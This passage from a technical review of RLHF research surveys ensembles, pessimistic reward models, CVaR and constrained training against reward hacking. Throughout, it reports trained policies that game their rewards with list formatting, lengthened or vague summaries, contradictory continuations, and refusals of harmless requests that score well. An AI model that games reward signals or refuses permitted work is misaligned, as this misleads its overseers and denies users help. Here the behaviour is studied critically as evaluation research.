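The plain mean scores highest in every column. In dialogue with five pretraining runs, the mean gains 3.7 points over a single model and the worst-case rule gains 1.3, so the worst-case rule loses about two thirds of the ensemble's gain. Caution did help with the smallest reward models on summaries, where subtracting a standard deviation gave 73.1% against 72.1% for the mean. Coste and colleagues' reward models were also small or noisy, and their results fit the same pattern, in which caution helps most when the reward models are poor.

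Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies by PPO, and the ensembles delayed reward hacking without preventing it. With the smallest reward models on summaries, lowering the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the larger T5 model's score from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the mean of five pretraining runs. For comparisons with the largest reward models, they used a second judge, PaLM 2, which hadn't seen the preference data. It also favored ensembles, but their win rates fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, a problem that was less apparent with the T5 judge. A judge trained on the same data as the reward models shares some of their mistakes and so understates the hacking.

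### Errors that every member makes

*Helping or Herding?* lists five behaviors that persisted despite ensembling, and this list is the most important part of the paper for anyone who wants to rely on disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found the behaviors by comparing trained policies with the human preference data.

In the dialogue task, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50% under the ensemble, and also under three of its five members used alone. In the preference data, the share was about 8% among both preferred and rejected answers, so people hadn't favored lists. On Reddit posts, summaries trained on the ensemble doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, and training exaggerated both tendencies. On news articles, where the reward measured factual consistency,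 summaries became much shorter and left out numbers. A reward meant to improve accuracy instead produced vague summaries, which make fewer claims that could be false.

The vague news summaries are also relevant to the drawbacks of caution, because they appeared without any conservative rule. Every ensemble member rewarded them.

These plots use the ensemble mean. A worst-case rule would have helped only if at least one member had scored the lists or the vague summaries lower, but Eisenstein and colleagues report that all the members agreed. They attribute this to ensembles estimating uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but poorly far from it. Training pushes the policy far from that boundary, into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

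This probably affects consequence predictors more than reward models, because few developers will pretrain five large language models to compare their forecasts.

### How much agreement is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a paper from August, work out what correlation does to an ensemble. Suppose each of K evaluators scores a response with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

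σ² × (1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K),

which is the same as the variance for K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2. At a correlation of 0.9, five are worth 1.09.

Disagreement falls as the evaluators' errors become more correlated. The expected variance across their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K, assuming that their constants for each prompt agree. With σ = 1 and K = 5, moving from independent errors to a correlation of 0.9 raises the variance of the average's error from 0.20 to 0.92 and lowers the disagreement from 0.80 to 0.08. A developer who looked only at the disagreement would wrongly conclude that the scores had become more reliable.

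Suppose answer X is truly worth 0 but has a feature that all five reward models overrate. Answer Y is truly worth 0.5, and the models are unsure about it in different ways.

| | True value | The five scores | Mean | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

Every rule favours X, the worse answer. The cautious rules favour it more strongly because they penalise Y for the models' disagreement and barely penalise X. With a KL weight of 0.1, training on the mean multiplies the odds of X against Y by about 150, and training on the worst case by about 3,000. Penalising disagreement protects the policy from errors that only some models make, but also pushes it towards errors that all of them make.

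No analysis of the five scores alone can detect the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The five scores for X would therefore be the same if X really were worth 1. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a check against the facts.

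Correlation between evaluators' errors matters more when the policy searches over more answers. Under a standard assumption about the tails of the errors, Afrin and Shihab show that the evaluators' average score is expected to overstate the best of n answers by at most √(2v log n), plus constants that apply to the whole prompt. Here v is the variance of the average score's error. For n = 64 and σ = 1, the bound without those constants is 2.88 for a single evaluator, 2.77 for five whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, and 1.29 for five with independent errors.

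Afrin and Shihab then measured real evaluators and found that four of them were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The true correlation is probably lower, because they had to use another learned model as the standard of quality, and noise in that standard looks the same as an error that all the evaluators share.

A separate test used 120 school maths problems, whose answers can be checked as right or wrong. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five evaluators chose among them. At least one answer was correct for 44 problems, so a perfect evaluator would have scored 44. The best single evaluator picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the plain mean for 12, and the worst-case rule, an uncertainty penalty and a weighting by covariance for 13 each. All of these fell far short of 44, and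 the cautious rules beat the mean by only one problem, which is too small a difference for this test to separate them.

### Error bars from a single model

If training several similar models gives so little independence, a developer might try to get the uncertainty from one model. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use ordinary preference data to train a reward model, PURM, that returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response's reward. PURM computes the probability that one response beats another by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over both reward distributions, so it can fit inconsistent labels by widening the distributions.

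PURM's penalty doesn't use σ directly. It uses the overlap between two responses' score distributions,

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))),

averaged over a large sample of recent responses. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distant ones. The reward is μ minus λ times the average overlap, with λ = 10.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested whether PURM's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data. They took reward models trained on ordinary preferences and ran them on mathematics, law, and Chinese and Japanese text, among other data. PURM's uncertainty rose, but the standard deviation across a five-member ensemble stayed about the same, which supports Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation that ensembles are overconfident far from their training data.

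They also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO on each kind of reward and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows each policy's highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred.

| Reward | Steps to the peak | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty (λ = 0.5) | 896 | 47.8% |
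| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM did best, and the ensembles did worse here than in Coste and colleagues' study. The ensembles delayed the decline by about 250 steps but hardly raised the peak, and two of the three ended below the single model.

However, the overlap measure penalizes outliers least, including bad ones. Suppose that λ = 10 and nearly all recent responses have μ = 0 and σ = 1. Another response like them overlaps fully with the rest and receives 0 − 10 = −10. A clearly bad response with μ = −4 and σ = 1 has an overlap of only 0.14 and receives about −5.4, which is higher than the average response's reward. A response with μ = 4 and σ = 1 receives about 2.6. A wide spread of scores across prompts would weaken this effect, and the win rates show that it didn't ruin training at this λ. Still, an answer that the model confidently overrates is also an outlier, which is a reason to doubt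 that PURM's penalty would catch it.

In December 2025, Liu, Lu and Sun, whose guarantee for best-of-n selection appears in the first theory section, used classical statistics to obtain their error bars. Their model allows for annotators who differ in reliability, and the width of an answer's error bar depends on how well the recorded comparisons cover answers with similar features. In simulations with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, their 95% intervals contained the true value 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time, while the average width fell from 2.5 to 1.3. The simulated annotators behaved exactly as the method assumes. If the model's features leave out something that matters, more comparisons will narrow the error bar around a wrong value, just as more simulated outcomes do.

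### Searching for the pessimistic reward

An ensemble contains a dissenting member only if some random seed happens to produce one. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for the dissenter directly. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

[average score of its own best-of-n answers − average score of a reference policy's answers] + w × (prediction loss on the human comparisons).

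At each step, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the current reward model scores them. The update then lowers the highest-scoring answer's score relative to that of a reference answer, while the loss term, with w = 10, keeps the model consistent with human comparisons. The resulting reward is close to the lowest that those comparisons allow. This resembles Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, but with one network in place of their set of world models.

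PET might catch errors that an ensemble misses. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a reward model that scores lists lower would fit the human comparisons about as well as one that scores them higher, and PET's search could find it. PET could do less about length, because people did prefer slightly longer summaries. This is conjecture, since Xu and colleagues report win rates and not how often particular hacks occur.

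They use PET to argue that the KL penalty itself causes needless pessimism. The penalty applies whether the new answers are worse or better, so it rules out good policies that happen to be far from the reference. If the reward model is already pessimistic, they say, the penalty only adds a second layer of caution. They trained 1-billion-parameter policies on the Reddit summaries and had a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, compare the results with human summaries:

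| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The table supports the narrower half of the argument. Adding the KL penalty to a pessimistic reward lowered the score by 4.8 points, and the policy without the penalty did well at a distance from the reference where the ordinary reward model collapsed. But the ordinary model with the KL penalty reached 40.2%, so replacing that penalty with PET gained only 0.6 points. The gain was larger on a task of completing film reviews with positive sentiment, where PET scored 98.3 and ordinary PPO 91.8. However, the judge for that task was the same model that had generated the training labels. PET also improved best-of-n selection, from 32.0% to 39.2% at n = 64,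 but only from 34.2% to 36.8% at n = 128.

Coste and colleagues still needed a small KL penalty with their cautious ensembles, and Eisenstein and colleagues regard ensembles and KL penalties as complementary. These findings fit together if a better reward model needs a weaker KL penalty, and PET is the one case where the best KL weight tested was zero. The worst-case ensemble variant of DPO, from February 2026, again relies on differences between ensemble members, so it would also miss an error that all of them share.

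### What the penalty costs

Eisenstein and colleagues' PPO results allow a direct comparison of how much a disagreement penalty and the KL penalty each reduce quality. The table gives average quality in the dialogue task, as the larger T5 model scored it, for ensembles from five pretraining runs. "Cautious" means the mean minus one standard deviation.

| KL weight β | 3 billion: single | 3 billion: mean | 3 billion: cautious | 220 million: single | 220 million: mean | 220 million: cautious |
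|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 2.32 | 2.55 | 2.53 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 2.02 | 2.20 | 2.17 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

With large reward models, the disagreement penalty never lowers quality by more than 0.03, while raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.025 to 0.3 lowers it by about 1.8. At β = 0.3 the choice of reward model hardly matters, because the policy barely changes. In these results, the KL penalty accounts for nearly all the lost quality, and a better reward model helps by letting the developer weaken that penalty. For the small reward models, the best β in the table is 0.1 with a single model and 0.05 with an ensemble. The disagreement penalty lowers quality more with these models, by 0.58 at the weakest KL penalty, where one might have expected it to help most,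 although the penalized ensemble still does far better than a single model.

Penalties on predicted quality also make an ensemble slightly worse than its plain mean at picking the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a standard test of this ability, Sun, Cheng and colleagues measured 82.9% for a single model, 84.8% for the mean of five, 84.0% with the variance penalty and 82.4% for the worst case, which takes the lowest of the five scores. On the safety questions the worst-case rule scored 73.9% against 78.5% for the mean, a real drawback for a rule that developers might adopt for safety. The lowest score depends on whichever model errs furthest on the low side, which adds noise to the comparison.

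The penalty weight λ matters more in some studies than in others. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values gave similar results. With PURM, λ = 0 behaved much like an ordinary reward model, λ = 10 worked best, and at λ = 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Hahami and colleagues' default, λ = 1/(2β), would give λ = 50 at the KL weight β = 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, a hundred times the value in their win-rate table. PURM penalises a different quantity, so its failure at λ = 50 doesn't refute the default, but the ensemble results don't support it either.

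None of these experiments measures over-refusal systematically. The closest evidence is two examples from Sun, Cheng and colleagues in which the policy trained on an ordinary reward model refused harmless requests and the policy trained with PURM answered them. In those cases, the first policy was hacking the reward by refusing. A reward model trained on safety preferences can overrate refusals, and penalizing uncertainty then makes the policy more helpful. Two examples are little evidence, but they count against the assumption that a more cautious reward always produces more cautious answers. Refusals in these experiments receive uncertain scores like any other response, but if a developer gives every refusal a fixed score of 0, as in the opening section's example, caution can only make refusing more attractive relative to answering.

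### What a synthetic judge can't show

These experiments use a gold model to define quality, so their results don't show the gold model's own blind spots. Coste and colleagues print sample answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained by PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that Sea-Tac is "a major hub". The policies trained with the cautious rules wrote readable answers. Coste and colleagues judge such answers strong, and they count as successes by the experiment's standard. But one put the airport about 43 miles away and the other about 70 miles east of the city, when it is some 14 miles south of downtown. A model with 1.4 billion parameters may not have learned the distance, and the gold score evidently didn't stop it from giving a false one.

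Flipped labels are also easier for an ensemble to handle than real human error. Real annotators make mistakes in consistent directions, such as favoring longer or more confident-sounding answers, and all members of an ensemble learn these mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors using real preferences. The gold-model experiment could hardly have found them, because if the gold model also favored long answers, it would score growing length as an improvement.

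The choice of model used to judge answers can change an experiment's conclusion. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned models from different families that they had set aside to judge quality. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite answers. Most advice that a consequence predictor would have to judge is open-ended. The scores are also averages over ordinary instructions, so a policy that gave one catastrophic answer in ten thousand would score almost the same as one that gave none, whether or not any member of the ensemble had predicted the harm.

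## Experiments that train on the worst share of outcomes

A policy's average score is a poor measure of its rare bad answers, because the many good ones outweigh them. Some research groups therefore update the policy only on its lowest-scoring responses, and others limit the distribution of harm scores instead of their average. In all these experiments, the "outcomes" in the worst share are the policy's own responses, not events that might follow from them.

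### Dropping the best responses

Chaudhary and colleagues call their method *risk-averse RLHF*. It changes one step of ordinary PPO training. At each iteration, the policy responds to a batch of B prompts and a fixed reward model scores the responses. Ordinary training updates the policy on the whole batch. Risk-averse RLHF sorts the responses by score and updates on only the lowest B₀, where

B₀ = B for the first i₀ iterations, and

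B₀ = B × max(α, 1 − K(i − i₀)) afterwards, rounded up.

Here i is the current iteration, and the constant K sets the pace so that B₀ reaches αB when 95% of training is over.

The delay matters because a policy trained only on failures may never learn how to succeed. If a new policy responds badly to every hostile prompt, the lowest-scoring 20% of its batch contains nothing worth imitating. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted the schedule from a 2022 method that Greenberg and colleagues designed to keep risk-averse training from getting stuck at a poor solution. They also start with a model that they have fine-tuned only on positive examples.

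In the film-review task, a run lasts 194 iterations, each batch holds 128 responses, and α is 40%. The policy trains on all 128 responses for the first 30 iterations. The number used for training then falls by about one every two iterations until it reaches 52, and only about the last nine iterations use the full degree of caution. Over the whole run, the policy trains on about 73% of the responses it writes, so the method is milder than training on only the worst 40% throughout.

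The main experiments use GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. It receives the opening of an IMDB film review, a Wikipedia comment from the Jigsaw dataset or web text from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and writes the next 32 to 48 tokens (word fragments). A classifier scores the continuation for positive sentiment or lack of toxicity. This table gives the average score (higher is better) on the worst prompts, the most negative or toxic openings in a test sample of 5,000.

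| Task and model | Untrained | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| IMDB, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

Risk-averse RLHF has the best result in every row. The IMDB gain is the largest but also the noisiest. Across three training runs, the standard deviation was 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version, so the gap of 0.72 is only about twice its standard error. The two toxicity gains are smaller but several times larger than the variation between runs. The result for GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, comes from a single run that covered only 70% of the training data before the computing time ran out.

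The method did not lower the average score either. Over all prompts, GPT-J scored 1.24 with risk-averse RLHF and 1.01 with ordinary RLHF, and GPT-2 scored 4.58 against 4.29 on RealToxicityPrompts, with one run each. Lowering α from 40% to 30% and then 20% raised GPT-2's average on IMDB from 1.57 to 1.74 and 1.76. Another run with α at 40% cut the full-batch phase from 30 iterations to one and scored 1.62, no worse than the 1.57 with the longer phase, so most of the benefit may come from the gradual decline in batch size.

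Risk-averse RLHF reduced fluency. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a fixed set of positive texts is under the policy, rose from 44.3 under ordinary RLHF to 47.4 under risk-averse RLHF on IMDB (lower is better). In the runs with smaller α, it rose from 46.3 to 47.5 and 48.6. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the increase to more aggressive changes in the policy. Their method also adjusts the KL weight using only the selected responses, so the policy may have moved further from its reference on the others.

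Perplexity doesn't capture a more serious problem, visible in the sample outputs. One reviewer writes that a film was awful and its plot stupid, and then begins a sentence about the acting. The risk-averse policy continues that it "was fantastic and I loved". This contradicts the rest of the review, but the classifier scores it +0.69, compared with −1.50 for ordinary RLHF's continuation. Because the same classifier supplies the training reward and scores the tests, the tail results can't show how much of the gain comes from contradictions like this one.

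### Bad prompts and bad responses

Selecting the worst outcomes across a batch mostly selects for prompts that tend to produce them. In the IMDB test set, 1,806 openings from negative reviews scored below −2.8, compared with 16 from positive reviews. In the Jigsaw training set, 30% of the prompts are toxic and α is 20%, so by the end of training the selected fifth could consist entirely of responses to toxic prompts. Showing the policy more toxic prompts in ordinary training might give much of the same benefit, which would be worth testing.

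Suppose a batch contains ten responses to a hard prompt, all scoring −2, and ten to an easy prompt, nine scoring +2 and one scoring −1. The worst 20% of the batch is four responses to the hard prompt. The update therefore leaves out the lapse on the easy prompt, which most resembles a rare failure. If the hard prompt has no good answer, the policy also trains only on a prompt where it cannot improve.

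Liu and colleagues take the worst share separately for each prompt, which would include the −1. Their method, *risk-conditioned RLHF*, also trains one policy for many values of α, so users can choose how cautious the model is when they use it. A hospital might choose a lower α than a novelist would.

Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw eight prompts and pair each with a risk level from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
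2. Have the policy write 32 responses to each prompt, given that risk level.
3. Compute each response's regularised score G, which is its reward minus the KL charge.
4. Have a small network predict the threshold η for that prompt and risk level.
5. Replace G with η − max(η − G, 0)/α, and update the policy and the threshold network.

Step 5 is the CVaR formula from the first theory section, applied to the policy's responses.

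The update to the threshold η is proportional to 1 − (share of responses below η)/α. At α = 0.2, if 4 of the 32 responses fall below η, the expression equals 0.375 and the threshold rises. If 10 fall below it, the expression equals −0.56 and the threshold falls. The threshold settles where about a fifth of the responses lie below it.

To make the policy depend on α, Liu and colleagues keep the original weights frozen and add five sets of small adjustments to the attention layers. A gating network turns α into a mixture of the five. For Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, this increases the parameter count by about 1% and training time by 8%. Writing the value of α into the prompt with an explanation gave weaker control.

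Blending a cautious policy with a permissive one doesn't work well either. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model can give a safe, balanced or unsafe response. The cautious policy gives these probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and the permissive policy gives them 1%, 1% and 98%. Averaging the two policies' logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities, gives the balanced response a probability of only about 5%. The blend mostly produces either the safe or the unsafe response, because neither policy has learned the behavior in between.

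### What the adjustable policy achieved

The clearest results come from a harmlessness task that covers 19 categories of harm. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues sampled 64 responses and averaged the harmlessness scores of the worst 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. None of these four levels appeared in training. The results are for Pythia-70M, averaged over five runs:

| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
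|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 7.49 | 8.87 | 9.10 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, a separate policy for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF, one policy | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single adjustable policy stays within 0.04 of separately trained ones. The plain policy at α = 0.1 does nearly as well and is never more than 0.1 behind. It beats the α = 0.9 policy on the worst 80% of responses, 9.14 to 8.74, where a milder setting should have had the advantage. On this task a developer could train once with strong caution (α = 0.1) and lose almost nothing. The trade-off is larger on IMDB, where the α = 0.1 policy scores 0.79 on the worst 80% and the α = 0.9 policy scores 0.89,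 although the standard deviations are about 0.25.

Users would want a milder setting to get more useful answers, but the experiments don't measure usefulness. The harmlessness score rewards a policy for refusing. As an independent check, Liu and colleagues used the language model Gemma 4 as a judge, but they instructed it to consider only how safe each response is. The separately trained policies won between 52% and 57% of these comparisons against the adjustable policy on the harmlessness task.

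The results for larger models deserve less weight. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments with Pythia-2.8B, which is forty times the size of Pythia-70M. The 72 scores for the untrained model, the model with α in its prompt and the policies trained at α from 0.1 to 0.7 are all higher than the Pythia-70M scores, by exactly 0.05 on the harmlessness task, 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts. Similarly, all 20 scores for the fixed-α policies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are 0.11 or 0.12 above those of Pythia-70M. Independent training runs would be very unlikely to produce such regular differences. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an error in preparing the tables, but until somebody repeats the runs, the larger-model results add little to the Pythia-70M evidence.

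Even at its strictest setting, α = 0.1, the method works on about the worst three of 32 responses, which is not a very rare tail. A response that the policy gives once in a thousand attempts appears in only 3% of such groups. On IMDB and RealToxicityPrompts, the score is a probability or its negative, so an appalling response can't score much lower than a bad one. Liu and colleagues motivate the work with rare, severe harms in medicine, law and disaster response, but their experiments come closer to training the policy to be reliably inoffensive.

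Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to choose α. They report that energy planners often test values from 0.1 down to 0.01, and that behavioral researchers have estimated α from people's recorded choices. The second approach is questionable for a public chatbot, because the person choosing α may not be the person harmed. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers of high-stakes systems restrict users to a validated range of α.

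### When the average and the tail agree

Caution lowered the average score so little in these experiments partly because each response has a fixed score. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with scores of 2, 1 and −3. A policy that always gives the first has an average of 2, a worst case of 2 and a CVaR of 2 at every α, and no other policy does better on any of these measures. With any number of prompts, giving the highest-scoring response to each one is still best both on average and in the tail.

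The two objectives therefore differ only while something prevents the policy from reaching that point, such as the KL penalty, the size of the model or a short training run. In that case, training on the average favors whichever change raises the total most, while training on CVaR favors improving the worst responses. This would explain why the α = 0.1 policy did well on nearly every measure of harmlessness, and why risk-averse RLHF could raise the average.

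It also limits what a developer who worries about consequences can learn from these results. In the opening section's example, answer A ranks higher by the mean and answer B ranks higher by CVaR, and further training does not remove that disagreement. The disagreement cannot arise in the experiments because each response gets a single number.

### Limits on average harm

A real conflict appears when helpfulness and harm have separate scores. *Safe RLHF*, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model r on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model c on judgments of harm. The policy then maximises

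average r − β × KL, subject to average c ≤ τ.

During training, a multiplier on the cost rises when the average exceeds the limit τ and falls when the average is well below it. Developers can set this limit instead of guessing a fixed weight for harm relative to helpfulness.

A limit on average cost still lets very safe responses offset terrible ones. With τ at −10, a policy passes if 99 responses in 100 have a cost of −12 and the other has a cost of 100, because the average is −10.88. HC-RLHF, a 2025 refinement, makes the limit hold with high probability, but it still limits only the average.

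*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of cost instead of averages. Its method, RAD, collects the costs of many responses from the policy in training and from a reference policy, the fine-tuned model that training started from, and compares the two sets quantile by quantile. The quantile Q(q) is the cost that a share q of a policy's responses do not exceed. If the trained policy's Q(q) is at or below the reference policy's for every q, the reference costs have *first-order stochastic dominance* over the trained policy's costs. Whatever cost a developer considers unacceptable, the trained policy then exceeds it no more often than the reference policy does.

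Full dominance is a hard condition to train on, so RAD uses a relaxed version:

the integral from 0 to 1 of w(q) × max(Q_ref(q) − Q_policy(q), 0) ≥ κ.

The left side adds up the improvements in cost, and the weight w(q) determines which quantiles count most. A constant weight counts them all equally. Weighting only the highest-cost quantiles corresponds to CVaR, and weighting a single quantile corresponds to value at risk. Chittepu and colleagues also test four weights that rise smoothly towards the costliest responses. They prove for the whole family of weights that, if no quantile gets worse, meeting the constraint lowers the corresponding risk measure by at least κ.

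To train the policy, RAD treats the comparison as an *optimal transport* problem, which means finding the most efficient way to move probability from one distribution to another. A small smoothing term makes the solution change gradually as the policy changes, so the training algorithm can compute a gradient.

### How the distributional limits performed

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. The reference policy's average cost was close to 0, so setting κ = 10 for RAD and τ = −10 for Safe RLHF required about the same average improvement from each. Both methods used the same reward and cost models. Before training with either method, 55% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses to held-out prompts were safe according to the cost model.

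The table gives the share of safe responses afterwards. It also gives wins, ties and losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful. The last column compares the reward model's helpfulness scores with those for Safe RLHF.

| Limit on cost | Safe responses | HarmBench: win / tie / loss (%) | Helpfulness |
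|---|---|---|---|
| Average (Safe RLHF) | 93% | | |
| RAD, constant weight | 92% | 38 / 22 / 40 | Similar |
| RAD, value at risk | 88% | 40 / 29 / 32 | Lower |
| RAD, linear weight | 94% | 34 / 37 / 29 | Lower |
| RAD, power weight | 96% | 30 / 49 / 21 | Similar |
| RAD, exponential weight | 96% | 28 / 52 / 20 | Similar |
| RAD, Wang weight | 96% | 25 / 50 / 26 | Similar |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29 / 47 / 25 | Lower |

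The power and exponential weights perform best. They reduce unsafe responses from 7% to 4%, beat Safe RLHF by 9 and 8 points on HarmBench, and keep helpfulness about the same. CVaR gives the highest share of safe responses but is somewhat less helpful. It also lowers the average cost less than Safe RLHF does, by 127 rather than 139 from the starting model, in arbitrary units. CVaR thus improved the worst share of outcomes but improved the average less than Safe RLHF did, a conflict mostly absent from the single-score experiments.

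Chittepu and colleagues say that RAD produces more safe responses than both baselines. This holds for five of the seven versions. The constant and value-at-risk versions produce fewer than Safe RLHF, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 points across three runs. On HarmBench, the variation between runs is about as large as most of the differences. HarmBench also contains only harmful requests, so a policy that refused everything would probably do well on it. The helpfulness scores come from the reward model used in training, and they don't separately test how often the policy refuses harmless requests.

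### A gap in the dominance rule

RAD's distributional constraint counts reductions in cost relative to the reference policy but ignores increases, so it can accept a policy with rare disasters that the constraint it was meant to improve on, a limit on average cost, would reject. Suppose the reference policy's responses all have a cost of 0, and a new policy has a cost of −11 in 99% of cases and +1,000 in the remaining 1%. With a constant weight, the improvement adds up to 0.99 × 11 ≈ 10.9, so the policy meets a requirement of κ = 10. Its average cost is about −0.9, so it fails Safe RLHF's limit of −10.

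A weight on the worst 1% would reject the new policy, because nothing in that share has improved. A weight on a wider range can fail in the same way if the rest of the range improves enough. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee depends on no quantile getting worse. They say that such deterioration typically shrinks towards zero as training converges, but the constraint does not enforce this. A developer could fix this by subtracting the quantiles that got worse, which would turn the constraint into a direct limit on the chosen risk measure.

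The training update has a related weakness. It gives a response credit for each tracked quantile at or above the response's own cost. A response whose cost is slightly above the highest tracked quantile therefore gets no credit, and neither does one whose cost is a thousand times higher, so RAD discourages both equally. A preference between two conversations similarly records which was worse, but not by how much.

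Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Expectations*, let the developer set targets for individual quantiles, such as one improvement at the fifth percentile of helpfulness and another at the first percentile of safety. Their method adds terms to the reward to enforce these targets. They tested it on conversation and on writing code, where an insecure program is an example of a rare bad output, and report better quality at the targeted quantiles with overall performance maintained.

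However, a target for one quantile, like value at risk, doesn't limit how bad the outcomes below that quantile can be. Even if the fifth percentile of safety reaches an acceptable level, the policy can still respond catastrophically 4% of the time. Setting several targets reduces this problem, but some share of responses always falls below the lowest target.

### The spread inside one response

None of these experiments applies CVaR to the predicted consequences of a single response. If a developer scores answer A by its average outcome, 0.4, a policy that always gives answer A gets the same score every time. Its quantiles are all equal and its CVaR is 0.4 at every risk level, so it counts as perfectly consistent under every rule in this section, even though one user in ten gets an outcome of −5.

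These methods therefore guard against the policy's own randomness. A developer can also reduce that randomness by other means, such as by having the model always give its most probable answer, but this would not change the uncertainty about what happens to the user.

A small change to the algorithm of Liu and colleagues would make it account for the consequences of responses. A predictor could simulate one outcome for each of the 32 responses, and the developer could use the value of that outcome in place of the reward. If the policy always gave answer A, the 32 scores would be draws from A's outcomes, and the worst fifth would average about −2 instead of 0.4. The threshold network could stay as it is, because it predicts one threshold per prompt. Training for 10,000 steps, with eight prompts per step and 32 responses per prompt, would require about 2.6 million simulated outcomes.

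This version would mix the spread between responses with the spread of outcomes, so it would also penalise a policy for offering varied advice when some of it had lower value. Its sample is also as small as before, so it would rarely include a one-in-a-thousand harm even if the predictor assigned that harm its true probability.

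## Experiments and developers' reports on penalising harm more than rewarding help

Unlike CVaR, an asymmetric penalty trains the policy on every outcome, but it weights harm more heavily than benefit. How much this reduces helpfulness depends mostly on the ratio between the two weights, and a developer can work out much of the effect before training starts.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an answer earns b if it is harmless and costs c if it is harmful, and refusing earns 0. If the probability of harm is p, the answer is worth (1 − p)b − pc on average. Answering beats refusing only when this is above 0, which means

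p < b / (b + c).

With b = 1 and c = 9, the policy should answer only when the probability of harm is below 10%. With c = 99, the limit is 1%. For answer A from the opening section, tripling the harm lowers the limit from about 17% to about 6%, which is below A's 10% risk.

The ratio c/b is the largest number of harmless answers that the developer will give up to prevent one harmful answer. Suppose that b = 1 and that, of 1,000 questions, 900 carry a 0.5% risk of harm, 80 a 5% risk and 20 a 50% risk. At c = 9 the policy refuses the last 20, half of which were harmless, and gives 8.5 harmful answers on average. At c = 99 it refuses 100 questions, 86 of them harmless, and gives 4.5 harmful answers. The heavier penalty therefore prevents four more harmful answers but also 76 more harmless ones, or 19 for each harmful answer prevented. To prevent the remaining 4.5, the developer would have to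 raise c above 199, and the policy would then refuse every question.

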